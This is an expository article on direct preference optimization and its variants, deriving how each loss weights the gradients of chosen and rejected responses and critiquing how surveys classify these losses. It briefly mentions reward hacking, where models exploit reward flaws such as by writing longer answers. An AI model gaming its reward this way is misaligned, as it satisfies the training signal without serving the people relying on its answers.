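# Classifying preference losses by how their gradients treat chosen and rejected responses

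## Preference losses, log-probabilities and gradients

Preference losses are training objectives that adjust a language model according to judgments about which answers are better. A typical training example has a prompt and two responses to it: a *chosen response*, which an annotator (a person or another AI model) preferred, and a *rejected response*. The university course slides *Instructions and Alignment (II)* (O'Connor, 2025) reproduce a pair adapted from the HH-RLHF dataset, for a prompt asking what malaria is. The chosen response quotes a definition from a public health agency, and the rejected response is an admission of not knowing. Some preference losses use single responses labelled good or bad, but pairs are more common.

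The best-known preference loss is direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to score responses as annotators would, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss computed directly from pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Researchers have since published many variants, many of which change only a line of the formula. DPO is no longer the centre of attention, but it is still used. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, that were trained with it, and says DPO can produce a good model but not the best one.

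DPO training can reduce the loss while making the chosen response less likely. Much of the theory of preference losses tries to explain this behavior. Understanding how it happens requires some background on probabilities and gradients.

### The probability of a response

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the network outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax probabilities always sum to one, so a token can gain probability only if at least one other token loses it. The same holds for whole responses to a prompt.

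The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response of $T$ tokens, $\pi_\theta$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, and $p_t$ for the probability that the model gives to the token at position $t$. Then

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_T, \qquad \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\log p_1+\log p_2+\cdots+\log p_T.$$

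Training code works with the second form, the log-probability. Lambert, in *Course Prereqs*, gives two reasons: a product of many small probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, and sums are easier to differentiate than products. For example, if a response has 50 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.135, each token has a natural log-probability of about −2, and the response has a log-probability of about −100. Its probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Such a small value is normal for a long response, because the model could have produced an enormous number of other responses.

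Log-probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more likely responses. Equal differences in log-probability correspond to equal ratios of probability, so a drop of 10 makes a response about 22,000 times less likely, whatever its initial probability.

The *margin* of a pair is the log-probability of the chosen response $y_w$ (the winner) minus that of the rejected response $y_l$ (the loser).

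### The DPO loss

Developers usually put a pretrained model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before applying DPO. SFT trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, raising the log-probability of those responses. Rafailov and colleagues start DPO training from the SFT model and keep a frozen copy of it as the *reference model*, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. When no SFT model exists, they make a reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone.

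The loss is based on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. In this model, each response has a hidden score, and the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equals one half when the two scores are equal.

Rafailov and colleagues get from there to a loss in three steps. They begin with the objective of RLHF, which is to maximise the average score $r(x,y)$ of the model's responses minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. A constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. This objective has a known best solution:

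$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\log Z(x).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. The second step is to solve the equation for the score, which turns out to be $\beta$ times the change in the response's log-probability from the reference model to $\pi^*$, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. The last step puts this score into the Bradley-Terry model. Since $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it is the same for both responses and disappears from the difference. What remains is a loss for one pair that involves nothing but log-probabilities. Let $\Delta_w$ be the chosen response's log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model, and let $\Delta_l$ be the same difference for the rejected response. Then

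$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_w-\Delta_l]\big).$$

The first term in the brackets, $\Delta_w$, measures how much more likely the chosen response is under the current model than under the reference model. The second measures the same for the rejected response. Their difference is the margin relative to the reference model. Because the reference model is frozen, this relative margin differs from the plain margin only by a fixed amount for each pair. The factor $\beta$ scales the relative margin, and the sigmoid turns the result into a probability that the annotator would prefer the chosen response. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low and close to zero when it is high. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

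A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference model. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried values from 0.05 to 1 on arithmetic problems and chose 0.1.

The subtraction that removes $Z(x)$ from the DPO loss also removes any equal shift in the log-probabilities of both responses. DPO therefore constrains the gap between the two log-probabilities but not their common level. Losses that depend on the two responses only through the difference between their log-probabilities are *margin-based*.

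### What a gradient step does

Training changes the parameters of the network in small steps. The gradient of a loss, written $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$, is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A gradient step moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L},$$

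where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For DPO on a single pair, with $u$ standing for the quantity inside the sigmoid, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-u)\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right].$$

Each step therefore adds a multiple of the chosen response's gradient to the parameters and subtracts the same multiple of the rejected response's gradient. Other losses give the two gradients different weights. The factor $\sigma(-u)$ is close to 1 when the model has the pair in the wrong order relative to the reference model, and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, so training concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

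Taken alone, one half of the bracket raises the probability of the chosen response, and the other half lowers the probability of the rejected response. But the same network computes both probabilities, so a parameter change that affects one response also changes the probability of the other.

The inner product of the two gradients, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, measures this side effect. If it is positive, then for a small enough step, raising one response's log-probability also raises the other's. If it is negative, raising one lowers the other, and if it is zero, the responses do not affect each other.

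Suppose a network has only two parameters, with a chosen gradient of (2, 1) and a rejected gradient of (1, 2). Their inner product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. A step of size 0.1 along the chosen gradient alone raises the chosen log-probability by about 0.1 × (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 0.5, but it also raises the rejected log-probability by about 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. A DPO-style step, which adds the chosen gradient and subtracts the rejected one, moves the parameters by 0.1 × (1, −1). The chosen log-probability then rises by only about 0.1 and the rejected one falls by about 0.1, because the effects of the two gradient terms mostly cancel.

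If the rejected gradient doubles to (2, 4), the same kind of step moves the parameters by (0, −0.3). The chosen log-probability then *falls* by 0.3 and the rejected log-probability falls by 1.2, so the margin still grows, by 0.9.

The side effect is also easy to observe in real networks with billions of parameters. Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on correct solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems, with no preference loss. The log-probabilities of the incorrect solutions, which the training never used, rose too and stayed close to those of the correct ones. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in two smaller models trained only on chosen responses. This is unsurprising because two answers to the same question share a language, a topic, a format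 and often most of their words, so much of what makes one more likely also makes the other more likely.

### How the margin can grow while both responses fall

Consider a pair in which both responses start with a log-probability of −100. After some training the chosen response stands at −110 and the rejected response at −130. Both have become less likely, but the margin has gone from 0 to 20. With $\beta$ = 0.1 and the starting model as reference, the DPO loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.13. Two other outcomes would have produced the same loss:

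| Outcome | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both fall | −110 | −130 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −90 | −110 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Both rise | −70 | −90 | 20 | 0.13 |

The loss alone does not distinguish the last three rows. In the row where both probabilities fall, the chosen response becomes about 22,000 times less likely and the rejected one about ten trillion times less likely. Spread over 50 tokens, the chosen response's drop lowers the typical token's probability only from about 0.135 to about 0.11. Still, most people would expect training on an answer marked as good to make it more likely, and the lost probability has to go to some other response.

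*Rethinking DPO* (2025) maps the loss for a pair whose reference probabilities are 0.4 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one. The loss is lowest as the rejected probability approaches zero, at almost any chosen probability, so an optimiser can minimise it by lowering the rejected probability alone.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues, in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), cite six papers from that year that observed the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses falling in real training runs. They call the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". Pang and colleagues found that under plain DPO, correct arithmetic solutions lost log-probability during training even as the margin widened. The drop was larger when they had first fine-tuned the model on those same solutions. Rafailov and colleagues, in *From r to Q* (2024), trained a 2.8-billion-parameter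 model to summarise Reddit posts. The probabilities of both responses fell relative to the reference model when SFT came first, but showed little discernible trend without SFT. They argued that the decline was to be expected.

Preference training often lowers the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses, but not always. Tajwar and colleagues saw both fall when they ran DPO on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with the AlpacaFarm dataset. When they ran it on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with the UltraFeedback dataset, the chosen response's log-probability rose and the rejected one's fell, as the textbook reading of DPO would suggest. They attribute the difference to Mistral's larger capacity and to UltraFeedback's response pairs, which come from models of different ability and are less alike. That is plausible, but the runs differ in both model and data, so the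 comparison does not show how much each contributed. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that on a summarisation dataset, both log-probabilities fell in one run and rose in another, while the margin grew in each. A rising log-probability for the rejected response is itself a problem if training was meant to stop the model from producing it.

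These results raise the question of whether to sort preference losses by their ingredients or by the training behaviour they cause. Surveys mostly sort them by ingredients, such as the kind of data a loss needs or the constraint it imposes, which anyone can read from the formula or training recipe before paying for a run. But two losses with different ingredients may affect the chosen and rejected responses in much the same way. Sorting by training behaviour would help a practitioner whose model has become less likely to give good answers see which losses cause that. However, a loss may not have a single behaviour to sort it by, since DPO itself behaved differently on Pythia and on Mistral.

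## How surveys classify preference losses

Since 2024, researchers have published at least six surveys that classify preference losses, either alone or with the rest of preference training. No two surveys use quite the same categories, and some open with criticism of earlier surveys. Most of the categories describe what goes into a method, but a few describe what training does to the model, and these are the closest to a classification by gradients.

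### Sorting by data, feedback and sampling

*Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song et al., 2024) divides preference learning into four elements: model, data, feedback and algorithm. Because it separates the source of the data from the algorithm, it rejects the common division between reinforcement learning and DPO-style training on a fixed dataset. It uses "online" and "offline" only to describe whether judgments about responses arrive during training or come from a stored dataset. DPO can run either way, and running it online requires only an evaluator that compares fresh responses from the model.

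Their account of algorithms starts very near the gradients. They write the update of every method, reinforcement learning included, in one form:

$$\nabla_\theta=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\delta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right].$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $o$ is a response of $|o|$ tokens, and $\delta$ is the "gradient coefficient", which sets the direction and size of each token's contribution to the gradient. DPO gives the chosen response a positive coefficient and the rejected response a negative one. Rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains on good responses and discards bad ones, gives the bad ones a coefficient of zero.

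Gao and colleagues sort methods by how many responses a method needs to compute $\delta$, rather than by the sign and size of $\delta$. Point-wise methods need one response, pair-wise methods need two, and list-wise methods need more than two. Methods in a fourth group change the prompt or the output instead of the model's parameters. This scheme puts some dissimilar methods together. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm of classic RLHF, is in the point-wise group with KTO, a loss for single responses labelled good or bad. ReMax, a simplified relative of PPO, subtracts the reward of a second response, so Gao and colleagues say it belongs with the pair-wise methods, but they discuss it with the point-wise ones to avoid introducing it abruptly.

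*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) keeps the division between online and offline methods. It also classifies methods by modality (text, speech, images and so on), language, and whether the reward applies to a whole sample or to each token. These categories suit a survey that also covers image and speech models, but they barely distinguish one text loss from another. Most well-known DPO variants fall under offline alignment, and the survey's main table has the same entries for DPO and GPO, a generalisation of DPO.

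A third 2024 survey, by Wang and colleagues, sorts work into reinforcement learning, reward modelling, feedback and optimisation. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, object that these categories overlap, because reinforcement learning is a kind of optimisation. They also find Gao's and Winata's schemes too simple because their broad categories hide technical differences. This criticism applies more to Winata's scheme than to Gao's, which at least separates losses for single responses from losses for pairs.

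### Sorting the variants of DPO

Liu and colleagues offer a finer scheme, restricted to DPO and its relatives. It has four dimensions:

| Dimension | Subdivisions |
|---|---|
| Data strategy | Quality (disagreement among annotators, how clearly one response is better, noise); feedback (point-wise, pair-wise, list-wise); granularity (token, step, sentence, turn) |
| Learning framework | Paradigm (offline, online, active); objective (several goals at once, self-play) |
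| Constraint mechanism | Reference model (none, or one that changes during training); divergence from it (for diversity or generalisation); safety |
| Model property | Generation (distribution shift, length bias); optimisation (likelihood collapse, alignment tax) |

In active learning, the developer asks annotators to compare only the most informative pairs, and in self-play, the model generates its own training data. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the responses in the training data and those the model now produces. The alignment tax is the loss of general abilities during preference training.

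Liu and colleagues say they derived the four dimensions from components of the DPO loss. This description fits the first three, since DPO has a dataset, a way of learning from it and a reference model. But the fourth covers length bias and likelihood collapse, which are outcomes of training with a loss rather than components of one. Because the scheme mixes components with outcomes, the same loss could be classified under both.

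An earlier survey with the same main title groups papers by the question they try to answer. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, begin by asking why anyone would choose DPO over RLHF, and then pose six more questions:

- How well does DPO's implicit reward, the score it gives a response through the change in log-probability, carry over to new data?
- What do other kinds of feedback offer?
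- What do the coefficient $\beta$ and the reference model do?
- How can developers run DPO online?
- How do models exploit flaws in the reward, for instance by writing longer answers?
- What general abilities do models lose?

The survey now covers work up to September 2025. Liu and colleagues grant that its questions help to identify problems, but say that they separate related methods. This criticism is fair. The losses CPO and SimPO both drop the reference model, but the survey puts CPO under $\beta$ and the reference model, and puts SimPO under reward hacking because SimPO adjusts for length.

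A different way to bring order is to derive the losses from a common parent. Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, start from the same RLHF objective as DPO but replace the reference model with a general "prior" $\zeta$, a distribution that the trained model should stay close to. The derivation then runs as before, and each response gets a score proportional to $\log\pi_\theta-\log\zeta$. Setting $\zeta=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives DPO. For SimPO, the prior contains the trained model itself, raised to the power $1-1/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the length of the response. Ignoring a second factor that supplies a target margin, the score becomes

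$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\Big(1-\frac{1}{|y|}\Big)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

which is the average log-probability per token that SimPO uses. The algebra is correct, but the derivation holds the prior fixed while it solves for the best model, and a prior that contains the model is not fixed. For SimPO, then, the result is closer to a change of notation than to an explanation of where the loss comes from.

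### Five losses in Liu and colleagues' scheme

Five well-known losses show how the four dimensions work in practice.

| Loss | How it differs from DPO | Category |
|---|---|---|
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | Uses a squared error that pulls the relative margin towards a fixed target | Data strategy: pair-wise feedback |
| KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) | Learns from single responses labelled good or bad | Data strategy: point-wise feedback |
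| Cal-DPO | Adds a calibration term to the preference loss | Data strategy: point-wise feedback |
| CPO (contrastive preference optimization) | Drops the reference model and adds an SFT term | Learning framework: offline learning; also constraint mechanism: reference-free |
| SimPO (simple preference optimization) | Drops the reference model, averages log-probability over tokens and sets a target margin | Constraint mechanism: reference-free; also model property: length bias |

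KTO's category identifies what sets it apart, but IPO's category, pair-wise feedback, also includes DPO and doesn't show how the two differ. Azar and colleagues designed IPO because DPO overfits. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training can push the margin up without limit. The squared error in IPO removes that incentive. Xiao and colleagues classify IPO more informatively by placing it under the implicit reward, which is the quantity it restrains.

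Liu and colleagues use the abbreviation CPO for three methods. The one in the table is the contrastive version. Of the other two, one trains a model on preferences between reasoning steps, and the other balances several objectives. They list the contrastive version under offline learning because it merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage, and again among the losses without a reference model.

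Cal-DPO is the most awkward case. Liu and colleagues place it under point-wise feedback, apparently because its calibration term makes the implicit reward of each response comparable to a true reward. In the same sentence they write that the term stops the likelihood of chosen responses from falling. Yet their scheme has a category for exactly that problem, likelihood collapse, with its own list of remedies:

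- DPO-Positive, which penalises a drop in the chosen response's log-probability
- the SFT term that Meta added to DPO for its Llama 3 models
- Flex-DPO, which slows the fall of the rejected response
- APO, which comes in one version that raises the chosen response and another that lowers both responses

The list omits Cal-DPO and CPO, although CPO also has an SFT term. Someone who looked in that category for losses that protect the chosen response would miss both.

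### Where the surveys mention falling chosen probability

Of the surveys, Liu and colleagues' gives the problem the most prominence. It has a category for likelihood collapse, defined as an unintended fall in the likelihood of both responses during DPO training. This is slightly narrower than likelihood displacement, which requires only the chosen response's likelihood to fall. The survey offers explanations based on gradients. The gradients that raise the chosen response's likelihood and lower the rejected one's can become entangled, and DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones, according to an analysis by Feng and colleagues. The category groups papers about the problem and its remedies rather than sorting losses by whether they cause it, so a reader learns that DPO is at risk but not whether IPO or SimPO is.

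Xiao and colleagues' survey discusses DPO's training dynamics under three separate questions. Under feedback, they write that DPO penalises only the difference between the two responses, and that in practice the likelihood of chosen responses falls over training. The remedy they give is a "hybrid" signal, which adds an SFT term to the preference loss. Under the implicit reward, they cite a proof by Yan and colleagues that the gradients of chosen and rejected responses are severely imbalanced. Under reward hacking, they cite Yan's finding that DPO pushes rejected responses down so far that probability moves to unpredictable outputs. Each placement makes sense for its question, but readers have to connect the three discussions themselves.

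In their discussion of pair-wise losses, Gao and colleagues briefly note that DPO tends to reduce the log-likelihood of the chosen response, which may encourage worse answers, and that DPO-Positive adds a penalty to counter this. None of Winata and colleagues' four dimensions concerns how a loss changes the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses.

### Finding papers, choosing a method, predicting behaviour

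A classification of losses can help readers find papers, help developers choose a method for the data they have, and help predict what a loss will do in training. A scheme may do well at one of these and badly at another, so the surveys' stated aims matter when judging their schemes.

The surveys all aim to give readers an overview of the field. Xiao and colleagues want to help researchers see new trends and open problems, and Winata and colleagues want to give researchers and practitioners something to build on. For this purpose, listing a loss in two categories is a minor fault and may even be convenient. It is worse to omit a loss from the category where readers will look for it, as happened with Cal-DPO.

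The surveys' categories are most useful for choosing a method. They match the limits a developer faces, many of which are fixed before training, and using them requires no calculation about gradients. A company that has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers cannot form pairs for DPO, but it can use KTO. A laboratory short of memory has a reason to consider CPO or SimPO, which need no reference model. Xiao and colleagues point out that a reference model doubles both the memory and the number of passes through a network. A developer whose model has become wordy can go straight to the losses listed under length bias.

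Some surveys advise readers on which method to use. Xiao and colleagues recommend DPO for developers with limited resources and for tasks where the better answer is clear, and RLHF for open-ended tasks and complex reasoning. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), practitioners typically restrict DPO to models that are already aligned and to clean datasets, because wrong labels distort the result. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, include a decision table that matches situations to methods, with SimPO as the default for most users. The table covers the situation of having only binary feedback but has no column for KTO, which they describe as the loss for binary feedback.

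Advice about which loss performs best is on weaker ground. Gao and colleagues leave that question to future work, because results vary from model to model and task to task. Liu and colleagues do promise practical guidance, and they base it on experiments, training four models with nine different losses and testing them on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. These are some of the average scores:

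| Starting model | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 25.4 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 31.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Base | 31.9 | 33.9 | 34.7 | 32.9 | 34.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 34.9 | 34.2 | 33.7 | 33.1 | 32.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 38.2 | 37.8 | 38.6 | 37.3 |

Like CPO, ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term and needs no reference model. Liu and colleagues classify both as offline and reference-free methods. The two scores differ by more than five points on Mistral-7B-Base, and their order reverses on the instruct models, which had already been instruction-tuned. Liu and colleagues write that ORPO consistently has the highest average on the two base models, but in their results SLiC-HF, an older loss, scores higher on LLaMA-3-8B-Base, at 35.1.

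The scores also count against using SimPO as a default, since it beats DPO on only one of the four models. Raheja and Pochhi list SimPO at 31.5% and DPO at 25.1% on LLaMA-3-8B, but those figures come from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to general instructions. The two sets of tests measure different things, so both results may be right. A developer with a particular model and task can't choose a loss from its category or a single recommendation alone.

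Only Raheja and Pochhi make the third claim. They sort methods along three axes: the statistical model of preference behind the loss, the mechanism that keeps the model near its starting point, and the source of the data. They call the scheme "predictive" because particular combinations of choices lead to particular failures.

Raheja and Pochhi's strongest support comes from the data axis, where a method's category does imply something about its behaviour. They cite a theorem by Song and colleagues about *coverage*, which is how well the training data represent the responses that a model might produce. Offline losses such as DPO and IPO are guaranteed to reach the best model only if the data cover the responses of every possible model. Online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best model's responses, because it generates new responses during training and can find good ones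 that the dataset lacks. Raheja and Pochhi also report a comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which better preference data improved results by 8% and switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%. A scheme based only on a loss's formula would miss the larger effect. The contrasting DPO runs on Pythia and Mistral also suggest that the formula is not enough, since they used the same loss with different models and datasets.

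Their predictions about other failures are less consistent. In the introduction, they attribute mode collapse, where a model keeps giving nearly the same answer, to too strong a penalty for leaving the reference model. In their table of failures, they attribute it to too weak a constraint and recommend a stronger penalty, so the two explanations call for opposite changes. They also give two causes for likelihood displacement, the limits of offline data in the introduction and an asymmetry in DPO's gradient in the table. The gradient asymmetry is not one of the three axes.

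DPO is margin-based, so the derivatives of its loss with respect to the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities are always equal in size and opposite in sign. Raheja and Pochhi incorrectly state that the loss has a larger derivative with respect to the rejected response's log-probability when the chosen response is the more likely of the two.

The inequality does hold for derivatives with respect to the probabilities, which is how Liu and colleagues describe Feng's result. Converting a derivative from log-probability to probability means dividing it by the probability, so if the chosen response is twice as likely as the rejected one, the derivative for the rejected response is twice as large. Even in this form, the asymmetry explains only why the rejected response's probability might fall faster than the chosen one's rises, not why the chosen one's would fall at all.

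Raheja and Pochhi suggest IPO as one remedy. IPO is also margin-based, so its two derivatives are equal and opposite. Its fixed target may limit how far training drives the two responses apart, but like DPO, it does not constrain their common level.

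## Sorting losses by the weights on the two gradients

DPO gives the chosen and rejected gradients equal weight, while most other preference losses give them different weights. These weights follow from each loss's formula and can be used to sort losses by how they change the model instead of by the data or constraint they need.

### Deriving the two weights

Write $z_w$ and $z_l$ for the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose that a loss $\mathcal{L}$ depends on the model only through these two numbers, and treat the reference model's log-probabilities as constants. The chain rule then splits the gradient of the loss into two parts:

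$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_w}\nabla_\theta z_w+\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_l}\nabla_\theta z_l.$$

Define the chosen weight as $d_w=-\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial z_w$ and the rejected weight as $d_l=\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial z_l$. The minus sign makes both weights positive in the usual case, where the loss falls as the chosen response becomes more likely and rises as the rejected one does. A gradient step is then

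$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\big(d_w\nabla_\theta z_w-d_l\nabla_\theta z_l\big).$$

Yuan and colleagues derived this update for margin-based losses. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended it to losses that score the two responses separately.

The model and the preference pair determine the two gradients, and the loss determines only their weights, $d_w$ and $d_l$. Factoring $d_l$ out of the step gives $\eta\,d_l\,\big(\tfrac{d_w}{d_l}\nabla_\theta z_w-\nabla_\theta z_l\big)$. The ratio $d_w/d_l$ therefore sets the step's direction, and $\eta\,d_l$ scales its length.

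This is exact for plain gradient descent. AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients, so the step is only roughly this mixture.

### The weights of nine losses

The table below gives the weights for the five losses from the survey comparison that use pairs of responses or can be written that way, and for several others. SLiC-HF stops pushing the two responses apart once the margin reaches a target, and has an SFT term. DIL-BCE belongs to a family of losses based on imitation learning. DDRO (direct density ratio optimization) is based on estimating how much more or less likely a response should be than under the reference model.

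As before, $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the log-probabilities relative to the reference model, or log-ratios. The relative margin is $\Delta=\Delta_w-\Delta_l$, the plain margin is $m=z_w-z_l$, and $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the response lengths in tokens. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)$ is the slope of the sigmoid. For SimPO and DPOP (the DPO-Positive loss), $u$ is the quantity inside each loss's sigmoid.

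| Loss | Chosen weight $d_w$ | Rejected weight $d_l$ | Weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ | 1 |
| IPO | $2\big(\tfrac{1}{2\beta}-\Delta\big)$ | $2\big(\tfrac{1}{2\beta}-\Delta\big)$ | 1 |
| SimPO | $\tfrac{\beta}{T_w}\sigma(-u)$ | $\tfrac{\beta}{T_l}\sigma(-u)$ | $T_l/T_w$ |
| CPO | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)+\lambda$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ | $1+\lambda/d_l$ |
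| SLiC-HF | $\mathbb{1}[m<\delta]+\lambda$ | $\mathbb{1}[m<\delta]$ | $1+\lambda$, then unlimited |
| DPOP | $(\beta+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta_w<0])\,\sigma(-u)$ | $\beta\sigma(-u)$ | 1 or $1+\lambda/\beta$ |
| KTO | $\lambda_w\sigma'(\Delta_w)$ | $\lambda_l\sigma'(\Delta_l)$ | Varies |
| DIL-BCE | $\sigma(-\Delta_w)$ | $\sigma(\Delta_l)$ | Varies |
| DDRO | 1 | $e^{\Delta_l}/(2-e^{\Delta_l})$ | Varies |

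The DPOP row follows from the loss as Yuan and colleagues write it, and the others match the derivations by Chen and colleagues.

As an example, suppose both responses in a pair start with a log-probability of −100 under both the model and the reference model, and that the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 50. The rejected response's log-probability under the model then falls by 4, while the chosen one's stays the same. We set $\beta$ to 0.1, except in SimPO, where it is 2 with a target margin of 1. We set every $\lambda$ and SLiC-HF's target $\delta$ to 1.

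| Loss | Weights at the start | Ratio | Weights after the fall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 and 0.05 | 1 | 0.040 and 0.040 | 1 |
| IPO | 10 and 10 | 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 |
| SimPO | 0.0054 and 0.0108 | 0.5 | 0.0048 and 0.0095 | 0.5 |
| CPO | 1.05 and 0.05 | 21 | 1.04 and 0.04 | 26 |
| SLiC-HF | 2 and 1 | 2 | 1 and 0 | Unlimited |
| DPOP | 0.05 and 0.05 | 1 | 0.040 and 0.040 | 1 |
| KTO | 0.25 and 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.018 | 14 |
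| DIL-BCE | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.018 | 28 |
| DDRO | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 0.009 | 108 |

**The ratio of the chosen and rejected weights is always 1** in DPO and IPO, although the two losses differ in how fast their weights shrink. R-DPO also belongs here because the length penalty it adds inside DPO's sigmoid changes both weights by the same factor.

**Ratio set by length.** SimPO averages each response's log-probability over its tokens, so the longer response gets the smaller weight. In this example, the chosen response is twice as long as the rejected one and gets half the weight. This partly offsets another effect of length, since the gradient of a longer response's log-probability sums contributions from more tokens.

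**Ratio raised by an SFT term.** CPO's SFT term adds a constant to the chosen weight. The rest of the chosen weight equals the rejected weight and shrinks as the margin grows. The ratio of chosen to rejected weight therefore rises from 21 at a margin of zero to about 85 at a margin of 20, where CPO is close to plain supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. In SLiC-HF the change is abrupt, because only the SFT term contributes to the gradient once the margin reaches its target. CPO has no reference model, so its ratio also differs between pairs at the start of training. If the rejected response begins 50 ahead in log-probability, CPO's weights are about 1.10 and 0.10, a ratio of 11.

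**Ratio changing with each response.** In KTO, DIL-BCE and DDRO, the chosen weight depends only on the chosen response (or is constant), and the rejected weight depends only on the rejected response. With the settings above, all three start at a ratio of 1, like DPO, and the weighting then shifts towards the chosen response as the rejected one becomes less likely. CPO's ratio also changes during training, so the groups overlap, but it never falls to 1.

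Losses in this last group can respond very differently when the chosen response loses probability. DIL-BCE pushes harder to restore it, while KTO pushes less. If both log-probabilities have fallen by 4, DIL-BCE's chosen weight has risen from 0.5 to 0.98, and its ratio is about 55. KTO's ratio is back at 1, and its chosen weight has dropped from 0.25 to 0.018 because $\sigma'$ is largest at zero and shrinks on both sides.

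DDRO's ratio can also fall. If the rejected response becomes more likely than under the reference model, the weight on its gradient rises steeply and approaches infinity as the response nears twice its reference probability. At $\Delta_l=0.5$, the ratio has already fallen to about 0.2.

### Margin-based and separable losses

Researchers have also sorted these losses by whether the two responses share a term. Yuan and colleagues use a wide definition of a margin-based loss, which covers more than losses of the plain difference $z_w-z_l$. Each log-probability may first pass through its own function, and the loss may include an extra term for the chosen response:

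$$\mathcal{L}=\ell\big(h_w(z_w)-h_l(z_l)\big)+\Lambda(z_w).$$

For DPO, $h_w$ and $h_l$ both multiply by $\beta$, and there is no extra term. SimPO's functions divide by length as well, and CPO's extra term is its SFT term. A separable loss, which Chen and colleagues call "disentangled", has the form

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell_w(\Delta_w)+\ell_l(\Delta_l).$$

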